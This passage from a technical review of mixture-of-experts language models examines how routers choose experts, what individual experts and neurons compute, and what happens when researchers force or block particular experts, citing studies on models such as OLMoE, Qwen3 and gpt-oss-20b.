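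### Distance between hidden states

Word, sense and position in a text can all affect routing because they all affect the hidden state, which is the only thing the router reads. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick turn this into a mathematical bound. For two tokens with hidden states h and h′,

‖Ph − Ph′‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ × ‖Π(h − h′)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h − h′)‖

The left side is the distance between the two lists of router scores. Π keeps only the directions in which the hidden states in a dataset vary most, and I − Π keeps the rest. ‖PΠ‖ is the most the router can stretch a difference along the main directions. When nearly all the variation lies in those directions, the last term is close to zero, and two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores.

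The router in the four-expert example from the start can multiply the difference between two states by at most 1.52. The states (2, 1) and (2, 1.1) are 0.1 apart, so their scores can differ by at most 0.152 in total. The actual difference is 0.112.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick checked the relationship in the middle layers of five trained models. For each pair of tokens in 16 passages of web text, they plotted the distance between the scores against the distance between the hidden states. The points formed a triangle. Pairs with close hidden states all had close scores, but when the hidden states were distant, the scores ranged from close to far apart.

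The paper's abstract describes similarity between hidden states as "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. The triangle supports sufficiency but not necessity. If similarity were necessary, tokens with distant hidden states could never use similar experts, but the plots contain many pairs that do. The paper's discussion also says that different hidden states can lead to similar experts. The bound does imply that two tokens with very different scores must have different hidden states.

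Hidden states also don't need to be similar to go to the same experts. A router with 64 experts that reads a hidden state of 2,048 numbers has only 64 outputs, so the hidden state can change in at least 1,984 independent directions without affecting any score. The four-expert router has no such direction, but it still sends (2, 1) and (1, −2), which are at right angles, to the same two experts, 1 and 3.

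Sufficiency holds for the scores but only roughly for the experts chosen, because a tiny difference can change which expert comes second. The same router sends (1, 0.9) to experts 1 and 3 and (1, 1.1) to experts 2 and 3. This also happens in real models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 1,200 most important of the 2,048 directions in the hidden states of 50,000 tokens of mathematical text. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of the tokens.

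When the word "apple" appeared in an everyday passage and in a passage about programming, gpt-oss-20b sent the two uses to mostly the same experts in its first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts showed a similar pattern. These illustrations use very few examples, but they agree with the larger test by Olson and colleagues and conflict with the OpenMoE finding that routing ignores context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that OpenMoE hadn't been trained for long enough.

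The explanation in terms of hidden states is therefore correct, but nearly true by definition. It doesn't explain what makes two hidden states similar, which the layers before the router determine.

### Writing style and upcoming words

The mathematical content of a text determines little of its routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took 60 language models' solutions to 30 competition problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the experts that together handled 80% of the processing, then compared the lists.

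Two solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of these experts. That was no higher than the overlap between two solutions to different problems by the same model. Two attempts at the same problem by the same model overlapped much more. (The abstract's wording could suggest that the experts of different models were compared, but each comparison was within one reading model.)

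The writer of a solution therefore influenced the routing about as much as the problem did. One explanation is that routers respond to style, such as notation and turns of phrase. This would favour the classification account if the same reasoning step went to different experts depending on its phrasing. But the lists cover whole solutions, and two writers may use different methods for the same problem. Different competition problems also often need the same steps, such as expanding a product. A better test would compare the routing of matching steps across solutions.

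A 60% overlap is also a smaller difference than it sounds, because each solution shares three quarters of its main experts with the other. If two lists of 20 experts share 15, they contain 25 different experts between them, and the overlap is 15/25, or 60%.

A model's routing while it reads a prompt poorly predicts its routing while it writes. In Ling-mini, pairs of related requests, such as one asking for a concept in plain language and another asking for it in mathematical language, had nearly identical routing up to the end of the prompt. Once the model began to answer, the routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing of the prompts did not predict which pairs would diverge.

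In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts for a difficult exam question as for a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by how often the model used them on a single handwritten paragraph. This raised the prediction loss on prompts about four topics by less than 10%. The loss rose substantially when the text included the model's answers, so the removed experts mattered for the answers.

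They suggest that the late layers are already preparing the first words of the reply, which in gpt-oss are almost the same for every prompt. Consistent with this, the convergence weakened when they removed the chat formatting, and it wasn't as strong in another model that doesn't write out its reasoning first. If the explanation is right, late routers sort tokens partly by what comes next, and two inputs about unrelated subjects can use the same experts because they lead to the same output. It would also help explain the standing committees, which were measured at the end of a prompt.

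The same work offers an explanation for the router's lower confidence on shuffled and reversed text, the possible confound mentioned earlier. During training, the router's weights line up with the main directions of variation in the hidden states. Hidden states from disordered text line up less well with those weights, so the experts' scores are closer together.

### How a router and its experts come to match

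A router's sorting rule is probably related to what its experts compute. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) explains why. Expert i's score is the product of the router's row rᵢ and the hidden state h, so the gradient for that row is a multiple of h. The neurons on the input side of the expert also multiply their weights by h, so their gradients are multiples of h too. Each token sent to an expert therefore moves the expert's input weights and its router row along the same line.

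For example, suppose the token (2, 1) goes to expert 1, and a higher score would reduce the loss. A training step might add 0.1 × (2, 1) to the row (1, 0), making it (1.2, 0.1). The token's score then rises from 2 to 2.5, and scores for similar tokens rise too. Over many steps, the row and the expert's input weights both become weighted sums of the hidden states that the expert received, but with different weightings.

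(In this analysis the softmax covers only the selected experts. In designs where it covers all of them, as in OLMoE, a token also changes the rows of experts that it didn't go to.)

In the trained models OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, tokens with a higher router score for an expert also produced a stronger response in that expert's first layer of neurons. To test whether experts use the information that the router sorts by, Ahrac and colleagues removed the component along each OLMoE expert's router row from that expert's input, while keeping the choice of experts and their weights fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical direction drawn from the expert's own weights. An expert's computation therefore often depends on the same feature that the router used to send it the token.

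If a router row is a summary of past inputs, a plain average of those inputs might work in its place. Ahrac and colleagues built a router with no trained weights, in which each expert keeps a running average of the hidden states it has received. Each new token goes to the experts whose averages are closest in direction to its own hidden state, after a small correction to balance the load. They trained models with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better and a score of 15 is equivalent to guessing among 15 equally likely tokens. The averaging router reached 15.40, and a learned router with the same kind of balancing reached 15.01.

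Sending each token to the experts whose past inputs it most resembles approximates most of what a learned router does. This is close to how the classification account describes the router. The approximation did worst on rare words, where it was furthest behind the learned router, and on tokens that fell between groups, so a learned router does something more useful in less typical cases. Held-out combinations might be among those cases, but the experiment didn't test any.

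Load balancing also affects what the router can respond to. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, for a simplified case, that a router trained only to balance its load will be unaffected by any direction that all the hidden states share. The shared direction changes every expert's score by the same amount. In the small example, adding 3 to all four scores changes neither the top two experts nor the softmax weights.

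Ahrac and colleagues found that router rows were nearly three times as similar when they trained a model with the usual balancing penalty instead of a bias for each expert. They argue that the penalty weakens specialisation by mixing every token into every row. But a component shared by all the rows doesn't affect the choice of experts, so similar rows alone don't show that the router sorts less well. The two models' perplexities, 15.09 and 15.01, were also very close.

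### Sorting by an arbitrary rule

A router's choice of categories would matter less if an arbitrary sorting worked as well. Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, tested this by replacing the learned router with a fixed table that assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert. The word "apple" goes to the same expert in every context, and that expert also handles an arbitrary set of other words. The expert still receives the full hidden state, so it can take the context into account.

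The researchers used Reddit discussions to train models with 64 experts in one layer and one expert active per token. They compared several versions of the table to the Switch Transformer, which has a learned router, and to a dense model that does the same amount of computation.

| How tokens reach experts | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Dense model, no experts | 24.96 |
| Learned router | 23.73 |
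| Random table | 23.27 |
| Table that balances the load | 23.23 |
| Table that puts similar tokens together | 23.99 |
| Table that spreads similar tokens across experts | 23.22 |
| Position in the text | 25.14 |

The random table did better than the learned router, so the learned categories brought no advantage here. Sending similar tokens to the same expert gave worse results than spreading them across experts. Roller and colleagues had tested spreading them out because they hypothesised that very similar tokens need fine distinctions, which take more capacity than a single expert has. Sorting by position, which carries almost no information about the token, was slightly worse than having no experts. The sorting rule therefore had to use some information about the input, but it didn't need to form meaningful groups.

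But with five expert layers of 16 experts each, the learned router did slightly better than the table, at 22.93 against 23.27. Roller and colleagues suggest that learning to route matters more when there are few experts. Learned routers have also improved since 2021, and the comparison covers only models that use one expert per token.

In more recent comparisons, routing that depends on the hidden state performs better. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, trained models of about 80 million parameters with 1,024 very small experts per layer. A standard learned router reached a perplexity of 32.76. The best version of a more compact router, which compares each token with a learned point for each expert, reached 33.93. When they froze those points at random locations, perplexity rose to 35.03, and sorting tokens by position gave 36.04.

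Ternovtsii and Bilak emphasise that routing design matters little, and five versions of their compact router did score within one point of each other. But random and position-based routing did worse than a dense model that used the same computation per token and reached 34.49, so the extra experts were of no use without learned routing. Ternovtsii and Bilak ran the random and position-based versions only once each, but the gaps were several times larger than the variation between repeated runs of other versions.

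*Self-Routing* (2026) describes a design that has no separate router and uses some of the numbers in the hidden state as the experts' scores. It performed about as well as a learned router on most of the language tests, while random routing did substantially worse. This fits the view that the earlier layers learn most of the sorting, because a trained router matrix adds little if those layers can put the scores directly into the hidden state.

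Routing can work well on average and still be poor for particular tokens. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four models, including OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. They left each model unchanged and compared the experts its trained router chose with other sets of the same size. The router chose well on tokens that the model predicted confidently. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, the router's scores did not predict which experts would help, and other sets of experts gave a lower loss.

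Trying many sets of experts and keeping the one that best predicts the known next word will produce some improvement by luck. A second experiment by Yoon and colleagues is less open to this objection, because the router selected experts without access to the answer. They retrained only the final layer's router in two models, which changed how many competition mathematics problems the models solved within a given number of attempts. At least some of the errors therefore seem to come from the choice of experts rather than the experts' abilities.

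They attribute the problem partly to the training loss, which depends only on the experts that ran. A model could therefore fail on an unfamiliar input even if one of its experts could handle it, because the router never sent that expert anything similar during training.

### When the category is an operation

Sorting by hidden state is compatible with both accounts, because a hidden state can represent almost anything about a token, including the operation required. An expert that handles only Roman addition could not solve XII × IV, but one that handles only multiplication, in any notation, still could. The two accounts would then differ little in practice.

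Even an arbitrary rule can produce such a category. In the notation task, a fixed table might happen to assign each of the five operation signs to its own expert. All multiplication signs would then go to the same expert, whatever the notation, although no part of the model had learned that they belong together.

A learned router's choice of expert depends on which differences between hidden states it ignores. Suppose a problem's hidden state has a notation component of length 3 and an operation component of length 1, and that the components for different notations and operations are all at right angles to each other. The state for XII × IV is then 1.4 away from the state for XII + IV and 4.2 away from the state for 12 × 4. A router that goes by overall similarity would therefore send XII × IV to an expert for Roman addition rather than one for Arabic multiplication.

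A linear router can instead depend only on the operation component and ignore the much larger difference in notation. It would then send XII × IV and 12 × 4 to the same expert even though their hidden states are far apart. The distant pairs with similar routing in the triangular plots could arise because routers discard irrelevant differences in this way, or because unrelated tokens share an expert.

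Even with this routing, the expert receives the whole hidden state, including the notation, so it could implement either a single rule or several separate procedures.

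## What do experts compute once a token reaches them?

Two experts could receive the same tokens and process them differently. To find out what an expert does, researchers have examined its neurons, the words its output makes more likely, and the effect of running it on tokens that the router would have sent elsewhere. They disagree about whether the expert is the right unit to study.

### Probing single neurons

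Each expert in OLMoE contains 1,024 neurons. Each neuron computes one number, called its activation, from the hidden state and adds a fixed vector to the expert's output in proportion to that number. Many neurons in dense models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Herbst and colleagues tested whether neurons inside experts have narrower roles.

They chose 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX (such as subscripts), 20 features of code (such as loops) and 10 features of plain text (such as capital letters). For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which fit it. They measured how much each neuron's average activation differed between the tokens that fit and those that didn't, and kept the k neurons with the largest differences. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the concept from those k activations alone. If the classifier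 succeeds with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the concept.

One study compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense models using F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines precision (the share of positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found). In the mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often came close to the best score reached with any number of neurons. In the dense models, a single neuron did much worse, and scores rose as more neurons were used. The advantage of the mixture-of-experts models was larger in those that activate a smaller fraction of their experts.

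The procedure favours the mixtures, though. Herbst and colleagues probed every expert in every layer and reported the best result for each concept. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, while the dense OLMo-7B has only 32 layers. An average OLMoE expert receives an eighth of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves about 156 for testing. With so few test tokens, the best of 1,024 scores will be partly due to luck. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts with about 78 test tokens each. This could partly explain the trend towards cleaner neurons in sparser models.

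The probes also used only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert. The sample was balanced before this filter but not necessarily after it. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert are digits, a classifier that always predicts "digit" has an F1 of 0.97 without using any neuron. The score would then reflect the router's sorting. Probes of this kind also cannot show how a neuron responds to tokens that its expert never receives.

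### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues next treated each expert as a unit and had a language model describe it. They covered all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a model from Baidu. The procedure works as follows:

1. They run two million tokens of varied text through the model, in snippets of 32 tokens.
2. For each token, they measure the expert's contribution as gᵢ‖Eᵢ(h)‖, its routing weight times the length of its output vector.
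3. They keep the 40 snippets that contain the expert's largest contributions.
4. A language model reads 20 of these snippets, along with the tokens that the expert's output promotes most at its peaks, and writes a label of 3 to 12 words.
5. A second language model reads the label and judges which of 20 further snippets fit it. Ten come from the same top 40 and ten from other experts in the layer.

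Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for the Qwen model often exceeded 0.9, but Lasy and colleagues point out that a judge that always answered yes would get 0.67. The test also covers only a small part of what an expert does. Two million tokens make 62,500 snippets, and an average OLMoE expert processes 250,000 of those tokens, but both the label and the test of it come from 40 snippets.

Lasy and colleagues wrote new labels with the same method and tested them on a broader sample of each expert's tokens. Only 15% of the snippets contained a token routed to the expert. They compared these labels with a list of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens and with their own method, RouterInterp.

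| Description of the expert | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| None (always answer yes) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Label from the largest contributions | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On OLMoE, the labels from the largest contributions did worse than the list of tokens, and 19% of experts had labels so narrow that they scored zero. The judge also followed stricter instructions than in the original test, so the lower scores don't come only from the broader sample.

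For each expert, RouterInterp picks the 45 sparse autoencoder features whose removal would most change whether the router selects that expert. A language model then writes descriptions using examples in which a feature is present and the token goes to the expert, and examples in which the feature is present but the token goes elsewhere. These descriptions are often lists of unrelated things. One expert responds to preprocessor directives in C and to herbs and spices, and another to medical conditions and electronic components.

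Lasy and colleagues argue that such combinations are useful because two kinds of input that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering much. An expert's 20 most predictive features fell into about 11 of 50 groups, while randomly assigned features would fall into about 17. With 50 groups, a single subject such as mathematics can be split across several, so the 11 groups may not be 11 unrelated subjects. Still, experts are less uniform than their short labels suggest.

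The two sets of descriptions also cover different things. RouterInterp describes when the router selects an expert, while the labels partly describe what the expert's output promotes. An expert could receive many unrelated kinds of token and do the same thing to all of them. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by content or by the processing they need.

Herbst and colleagues examined five experts whose labels scored badly, and each label included a restriction that the expert did not have. One label limited a Qwen expert to philosophical, legal or logical propositions, because the examples included Socrates and Murphy's law, but the expert was also active in explanations and statements of cause in technical, business and everyday text. Another label limited an OLMoE expert to verbs of achievement, but the expert also promoted ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".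 These failures give some support to the transfer account, because the experts did similar work across subjects. They also show that automatic labels can make an expert seem narrower than it is.

### Operations that stay in one setting

Herbst and colleagues conclude from the labels that experts carry out fine-grained tasks, such as completing a word or closing a bracket, rather than specialising in broad subjects or simply processing particular words. Many of these tasks combine an operation with a setting, as in the table below. The last column gives cases, not included in the experiments, that need a similar operation in another setting.

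| Expert | What it promotes | Usual setting | Untested case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closing brackets | LaTeX formulas | Nested lists in Python |
| OLMoE, layer 14, expert 59 | Terms from the rules of a game | Role-playing games | The rules of a sport |
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | The next part of a rare word | Chemical names | Rare legal terms |
| Qwen3, layer 44, expert 12 | Names of provinces and districts | Iran | Peru |

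Some of the operations may have little that could transfer. Facts about the districts of Iran don't help with the districts of Peru, so an expert that stores them would be narrow whether or not experts can generalise. The bracket expert is a better test of generalisation, because the rule for brackets is much the same in Python. Other experts already work in many settings. One in ERNIE is active on words such as "and" and "or" and promotes likely continuations, such as "like" after "boots and the".

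The specialisation scores described earlier offer a check that doesn't depend on written labels. In OLMoE's late layers, functional specialisation, which measures the tokens an expert promotes, was much higher with 5,000 narrow groups of tokens than with ten broad ones. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts perform fine-grained tasks, since an expert on a broad subject should already score highly with ten groups. However, splitting groups can raise this kind of score but never lower it. An expert that promoted legal words, but some of them far more than others, would also score higher with finer groups.

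Like the bracket expert, the expert on role-playing games scored much lower for its inputs (0.102) than for its outputs (0.417). It mostly receives common words such as "and" and "into", and promotes terms such as "dungeon" when the context is a game. That context comes from the hidden state rather than from the word itself.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether experts have the effects their labels predict. They picked ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers, and a language model used each expert's label to write 20 test cases. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the second "the" could be the trigger and "room" the target. They ranked the layer's 64 experts by how much each one's output directly raised the target's score.

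In most cases, the chosen expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. The top eight is a weak standard because only eight of the 64 experts run, so any of those eight that raises the target's score at all will rank ahead of the 56 that contribute nothing. On prompts written for other experts, the router left out the chosen expert 80% of the time, close to the 87.5% we would expect for an average expert on any text.

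The contrast between the two kinds of prompt still shows that the labels predict when an expert will run and roughly what it will promote. But the ranking comes from tracing the expert's output directly to the final word scores in an unchanged model, which leaves out the expert's effects on later layers. It doesn't show what the model would write without the expert. The test cases also come from the labels, so they only cover the setting each label names.

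For example, one expert's label is about names from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African ones, and it scored 0.88. The test cases included Tokyo and Narendra Modi. A closer look suggested that the expert responds to patterns of letters, such as "iy" and "awa", and promotes similar fragments. One of the passages that activated it most was a notice from the finance website GuruFocus.com. An expert for non-Western names and an expert for letter patterns would both pass the test on Tokyo, but they would differ on an invented brand name.

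### Dividing the output into features

An exact calculation can replace the choice of example snippets. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of an expert layer instead of its input. The activation of a feature is f = w · y + b, where y is the layer's output and w and b are learned. Since y is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, the activation splits into a separate term for each expert:

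f = b + Σ gᵢ (w · Eᵢ(h)), summed over the selected experts i

In the four-expert example from the start, expert 1 returned (4, 0) with weight 0.502 and expert 3 returned (0, 2) with weight 0.304. For a feature with w = (1, 0.5), expert 1 contributes 2.01 and expert 3 contributes 0.30. Expert 1 therefore supplies 87% of the feature's activation, although it has only 62% of the two experts' combined routing weight.

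Zhuo and colleagues found a similar concentration in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained about a million features per layer and averaged the experts' contributions over 1.5 billion tokens. In layer 30, the expert with the largest routing weight had 23% of the total weight on average, while the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of its activation. An expert "dominates" a feature if it supplies at least a fifth of the feature's activation by this averaged measure, so a feature with one dominant expert can still get most of its activation from others. In layer 30, 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert, 23% had two, and most pairs of experts dominated almost none of the same features.

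A language model described a sample of up to 2,000 features for each expert in layer 30. Some experts had clear themes.

| Theme | Share of the expert's features | Share among other experts' features |
|---|---|---|
| Java (expert 50) | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Front-end web code (expert 57) | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry (expert 1) | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials (expert 76) | 59.1% | 6.7% |

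These four experts look much more coherent than those Lasy and colleagues describe. But they are selected examples, and another expert in the layer combined algorithms with exercise and health. Zhuo and colleagues also count features of the layer's output, while Lasy and colleagues count features that predict routing. The Qwen model has four times as many experts per layer as gpt-oss-20b, so each of its experts could cover less.

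A model can have separate experts for Java and web code without having learned the same programming operations twice. Many of the Java expert's features concern particular Java and Android libraries, which have little use in other languages. Counting features also gives a fact about one library as much weight as an operation the model uses constantly, so an expert that mostly uses a few general features could still look like a Java specialist. Other experts that run on the same token might also perform the operations that the two languages share.

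The layer contains some candidates for that role. When a language model grouped the 128 experts by their labels, 21 fell into a group for the form of text, such as punctuation, delimiters and document structure, which occur in every subject. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that removing an expert would mainly affect the features it dominates, but they did not test this. Testing it on one of these 21 experts could show whether its removal does the same kind of damage in different subjects.

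### Different neurons for different subjects

An expert can serve several subjects by using different neurons for each. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every neuron by how much it adds to a layer's output on a given kind of text:

importance = √(Σ (g a)²) × ‖w‖, summed over the tokens

g is the routing weight of the neuron's expert, a is the neuron's activation, and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector that the neuron writes. A neuron therefore scores low if the router rarely selects its expert, even if the neuron activates strongly when that expert runs.

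They applied this score to six models and nine kinds of text: free-form and multiple-choice versions of chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese text, plus free-form code. They split the 128 documents of each kind into halves and found the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each half.

| Texts compared | Share of top neurons in common |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the same kind | 58–74% |
| Different kinds | 15–24% |
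| Neurons picked at random | about 6% |

Part of the agreement between two halves could come from both halves using the same experts. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap they would expect if the same number of neurons came from each expert but were chosen at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so a kind of text relies on particular neurons as well as particular experts.

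Most of the neurons that were important for only one kind of text were in a few experts. For a given kind of text, an average of between 13% and 23% of experts had significantly more than their share of these neurons, and together those experts held 66% to 83% of them. The router also tended to send that kind of text to those experts. The same experts processed other kinds too, which helps to explain why some studies find that experts specialise by subject and others find that they don't.

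We can distinguish the two toy models from earlier by their neurons, even though their routing tables are identical. The multiplication expert would get the same label in both, but multiplication in digits and multiplication in number words would use mostly different neurons of that expert in the patchwork model and mostly the same ones in the single-rule model.

Zhou and colleagues' closest comparison was between free-form and multiple-choice text on the same subject. The two formats shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, while two halves of text in the same format shared 61% to 67%. This looks more like the patchwork model, but the formats also require different operations, since one involves writing an answer and the other choosing one. A test for reuse would have to keep the operation the same while changing the format.

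Different kinds of text share 15% to 24% of their top neurons, which is also well above chance, and some of these neurons may perform shared operations. Zhou and colleagues trace part of this overlap to tokens that occur in all kinds of text. They also report from an ablation that models rely on a domain's top neurons. But the importance score only measures how much a neuron adds to the output, so a neuron that is important for mathematics could be handling common symbols rather than calculating.

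They also followed neurons through training in three families of openly published models. During pre-training, the ranking of neurons by importance kept changing even while the ranking of experts was fairly stable. The median correlation between consecutive saved copies was 0.84 to 0.94 during pre-training and above 0.99 in later training stages. So an expert's computation can keep changing after its importance relative to other experts seems settled.

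### Sequences of experts

A token passes through experts in many layers, and the whole sequence may be a better guide to how the token is processed than any single expert. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) call the sequence of top-ranked experts a path. They argue that a single expert responds to unrelated inputs, while tokens that share a path usually share a meaning or function.

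In one example, they followed 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some introduced a list, some marked the type of a variable in Python, and some separated hours from minutes. The colons took visibly different paths depending on their use. In another example, they recorded the paths of about ten million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. One path contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

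Some of this coherence comes from how specific a path is. With 32 experts per layer, nine layers allow about 35 trillion paths, so tokens that share a path must have been similar, in the features the router uses, at nine layers in a row. A control experiment partly addresses this objection. Ye and colleagues split each hidden state into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that does not. They sorted each part into 32 clusters per layer and grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers.

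Both parts produced groups that were easy to interpret. Ten tokens sampled from a group based on the part the router ignores were nearly always the same token, with an average of 1.1 different tokens per sample. The average was 4.3 for groups based on the part that affects routing. At the same level of detail, routing therefore grouped different words with related meanings, which is some evidence against the idea that routers sort mainly by surface form.

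The ignored part also predicted the next layer's choice of expert better than the other part did. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that experts transform information the current router doesn't use into the signal that the next router uses. This would be a natural way to build the readers and operation modules of the notation task, with one layer converting the numerals and a later router sorting the result by operation. But the probe's success shows only that the information is present. The ignored part also has far more dimensions, which gives a probe more to work with.

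If two tokens share a path, the same experts processed both, but this doesn't show that the experts did the same thing to each token. In the patchwork model, digits and Roman numerals could follow identical paths through the operation experts, and those experts could still handle them with separate procedures. Paths describe how a model groups its inputs better than single experts do, but they don't replace the study of neurons.

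### Running experts on inputs the router would send elsewhere

Most of this evidence describes experts on the tokens they normally process. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) instead bypassed the router in image models with 4, 8 or 16 experts. They trained the models on 100,000 photographs without category labels, then ran every test image through every expert and measured the strength of each response by the length of the expert's output vector.

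One expert that seemed to prefer deer turned out to respond to grainy, finely detailed images, whether or not they showed deer. The researchers found this by using a second set of photographs, which covers 1,854 kinds of object. With the first set, the router's choices had suggested that the experts specialised in categories such as animals or vehicles, and the photographs that drew the strongest responses from each expert also seemed to fall into categories. The deer photographs in that set happened to be grainy and finely detailed.

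In a four-expert model, 66 properties that people use to compare objects (such as whether something is metallic or related to food) explained 42% to 54% of the variation in the router's scores but only 13% to 20% of the variation in the experts' responses. The router's choices are therefore easier to describe in human terms than the experts' responses.

This tests an expert outside its usual category and shows that its preference can extend beyond the inputs it normally receives. But a strong response is not necessarily useful. For example, a bracket expert might respond strongly to Python and still close the brackets in the wrong order.

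In language models, researchers can change which experts run and look at the words that follow. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* describes such experiments on one of the small models from Ternovtsii and Bilak's comparison of routers, with 1,024 tiny experts in each of eight layers. Each expert is in effect a single neuron. It reads the hidden state along one direction and writes along another:

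E(h) = u × s(v · h)

Here v and u are the two directions and s is a fixed curve. Multiplying u by the matrix that the model uses to score words shows which words the expert promotes. One expert promotes "before", "after" and "earlier", and another promotes the names of European capitals. On manual inspection, about 15% of the 8,192 experts had a single clear theme, while 65% mixed several themes. So even an expert with only one output direction usually has no simple description.

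The model's router compares each token with a learned point for each expert, so the researchers could steer the model by moving tokens towards a chosen expert's point. Steering towards an expert for words about time raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts, including unrelated ones such as "The recipe calls for". The probability rose in 98% of cases. A similar test with a geographic expert gave a median increase of 56%.

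Removing experts had more limited effects. Blocking one expert for time words lowered the probability of those words by 34% on prompts about time, and blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking a randomly chosen expert had no effect. Blocking experts for numbers or for linking words such as "moreover" also had no effect, probably because the router rarely selected those experts for the test prompts. Replacing the geographic expert's output vector lowered the probability of place words by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts.

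These interventions show that particular experts matter for particular words. But the design almost guarantees that an expert will have a similar effect outside its usual category. Each expert can only add more or less of the same vector, so one that promotes words about time does so whatever the sentence is about. This is close to the constant experts in the proof by He and colleagues. An ordinary expert combines hundreds or thousands of such neurons, and we would need to know which of them respond to an unfamiliar token.

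Very small experts may still be easier to understand. Lasy and colleagues cite Monet (Park and colleagues, 2025), a model with far more experts than usual, as evidence that routing becomes easier to interpret as the number of experts grows. A tiny expert has less room for several procedures, but a model made of tiny experts could still need many of them for one operation. Researchers would then have to look for reuse in the combinations of experts that the router selects, rather than in the neurons inside each expert.

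Athmaram, Rao and Ma (*What MoE Routing Controls*, 2026) tested full-sized experts by forcing tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B onto the paths that Ye and colleagues had described. For each layer, they found the expert that the router most often ranked first for tokens of a chosen type, then added a fixed amount to that expert's router score. That expert then joined the selected set, and the router still picked the other seven. The hidden state going into the first changed layer stayed the same, so any difference in the output came from the change of experts.

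When colons from Python type annotations were sent down the path for clock times, the model wrote digits instead of types. Digits rose from 9% to 79% of the characters, compared with 2% on a random path. The experts for clock times thus pushed the model strongly towards digits, but one result was 188108824081, which is neither a time nor a type and is of no use to the program.

This resembles the wrong answer that a Roman addition expert would give to XII × IV, because the output suits the expert's usual category rather than the problem. But it doesn't favour the classification account, because even a fully general expert for writing numbers would fail here, where a type annotation doesn't call for a number. The test would need two categories that require the same operation, such as LaTeX and Python, which both require closing brackets.

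Athmaram and colleagues also built a path from Chinese words about religion and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts. English religious words became about seven times as likely as on a random path, and words on a second list, not used to build the path, became 12 times as likely. The total probability of the religious words was still below 1%, and the text hardly changed. Of nine concepts, only religion and money had strong effects. Steering towards nature made words about nature less likely and words about religion more likely.

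The paper attributes the difference between digits and religion to what happens after the first word. Once the model has written a digit, more digits become likely without any steering. Changing the experts for only the first four tokens was enough to raise the share of digits to 60%. So even when forcing experts changes the text a lot, those experts may only have started a pattern that the rest of the model continued.

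The intervention also gave the forced experts a weight of about 0.96, whereas a top-ranked expert normally gets about 0.42. With a weight of 0.42, an expert for religion still made religious words 3.5 times as likely as in the unchanged model, although the increase on the second list was not statistically significant. With a weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts that matched the religion expert in how often they ran, or in the size of their output, did not reproduce the effect, so the effect depended on what the chosen expert computes.

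The Chinese path shows that experts chosen for their role in one language can affect words in another. But the model had trained on both languages, and the same experts may have processed religious text in each, so the experiment doesn't test a combination held out of training.

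## Are the same experts reused across languages, domains and new tasks?

Languages provide a natural version of the notation task, because a problem needs the same arithmetic in English and in Bengali. If the same experts work on both versions, they may hold operations that don't depend on the language. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared routing across languages, then changed the routing to see whether the models' answers improved.

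### How routes in different languages converge

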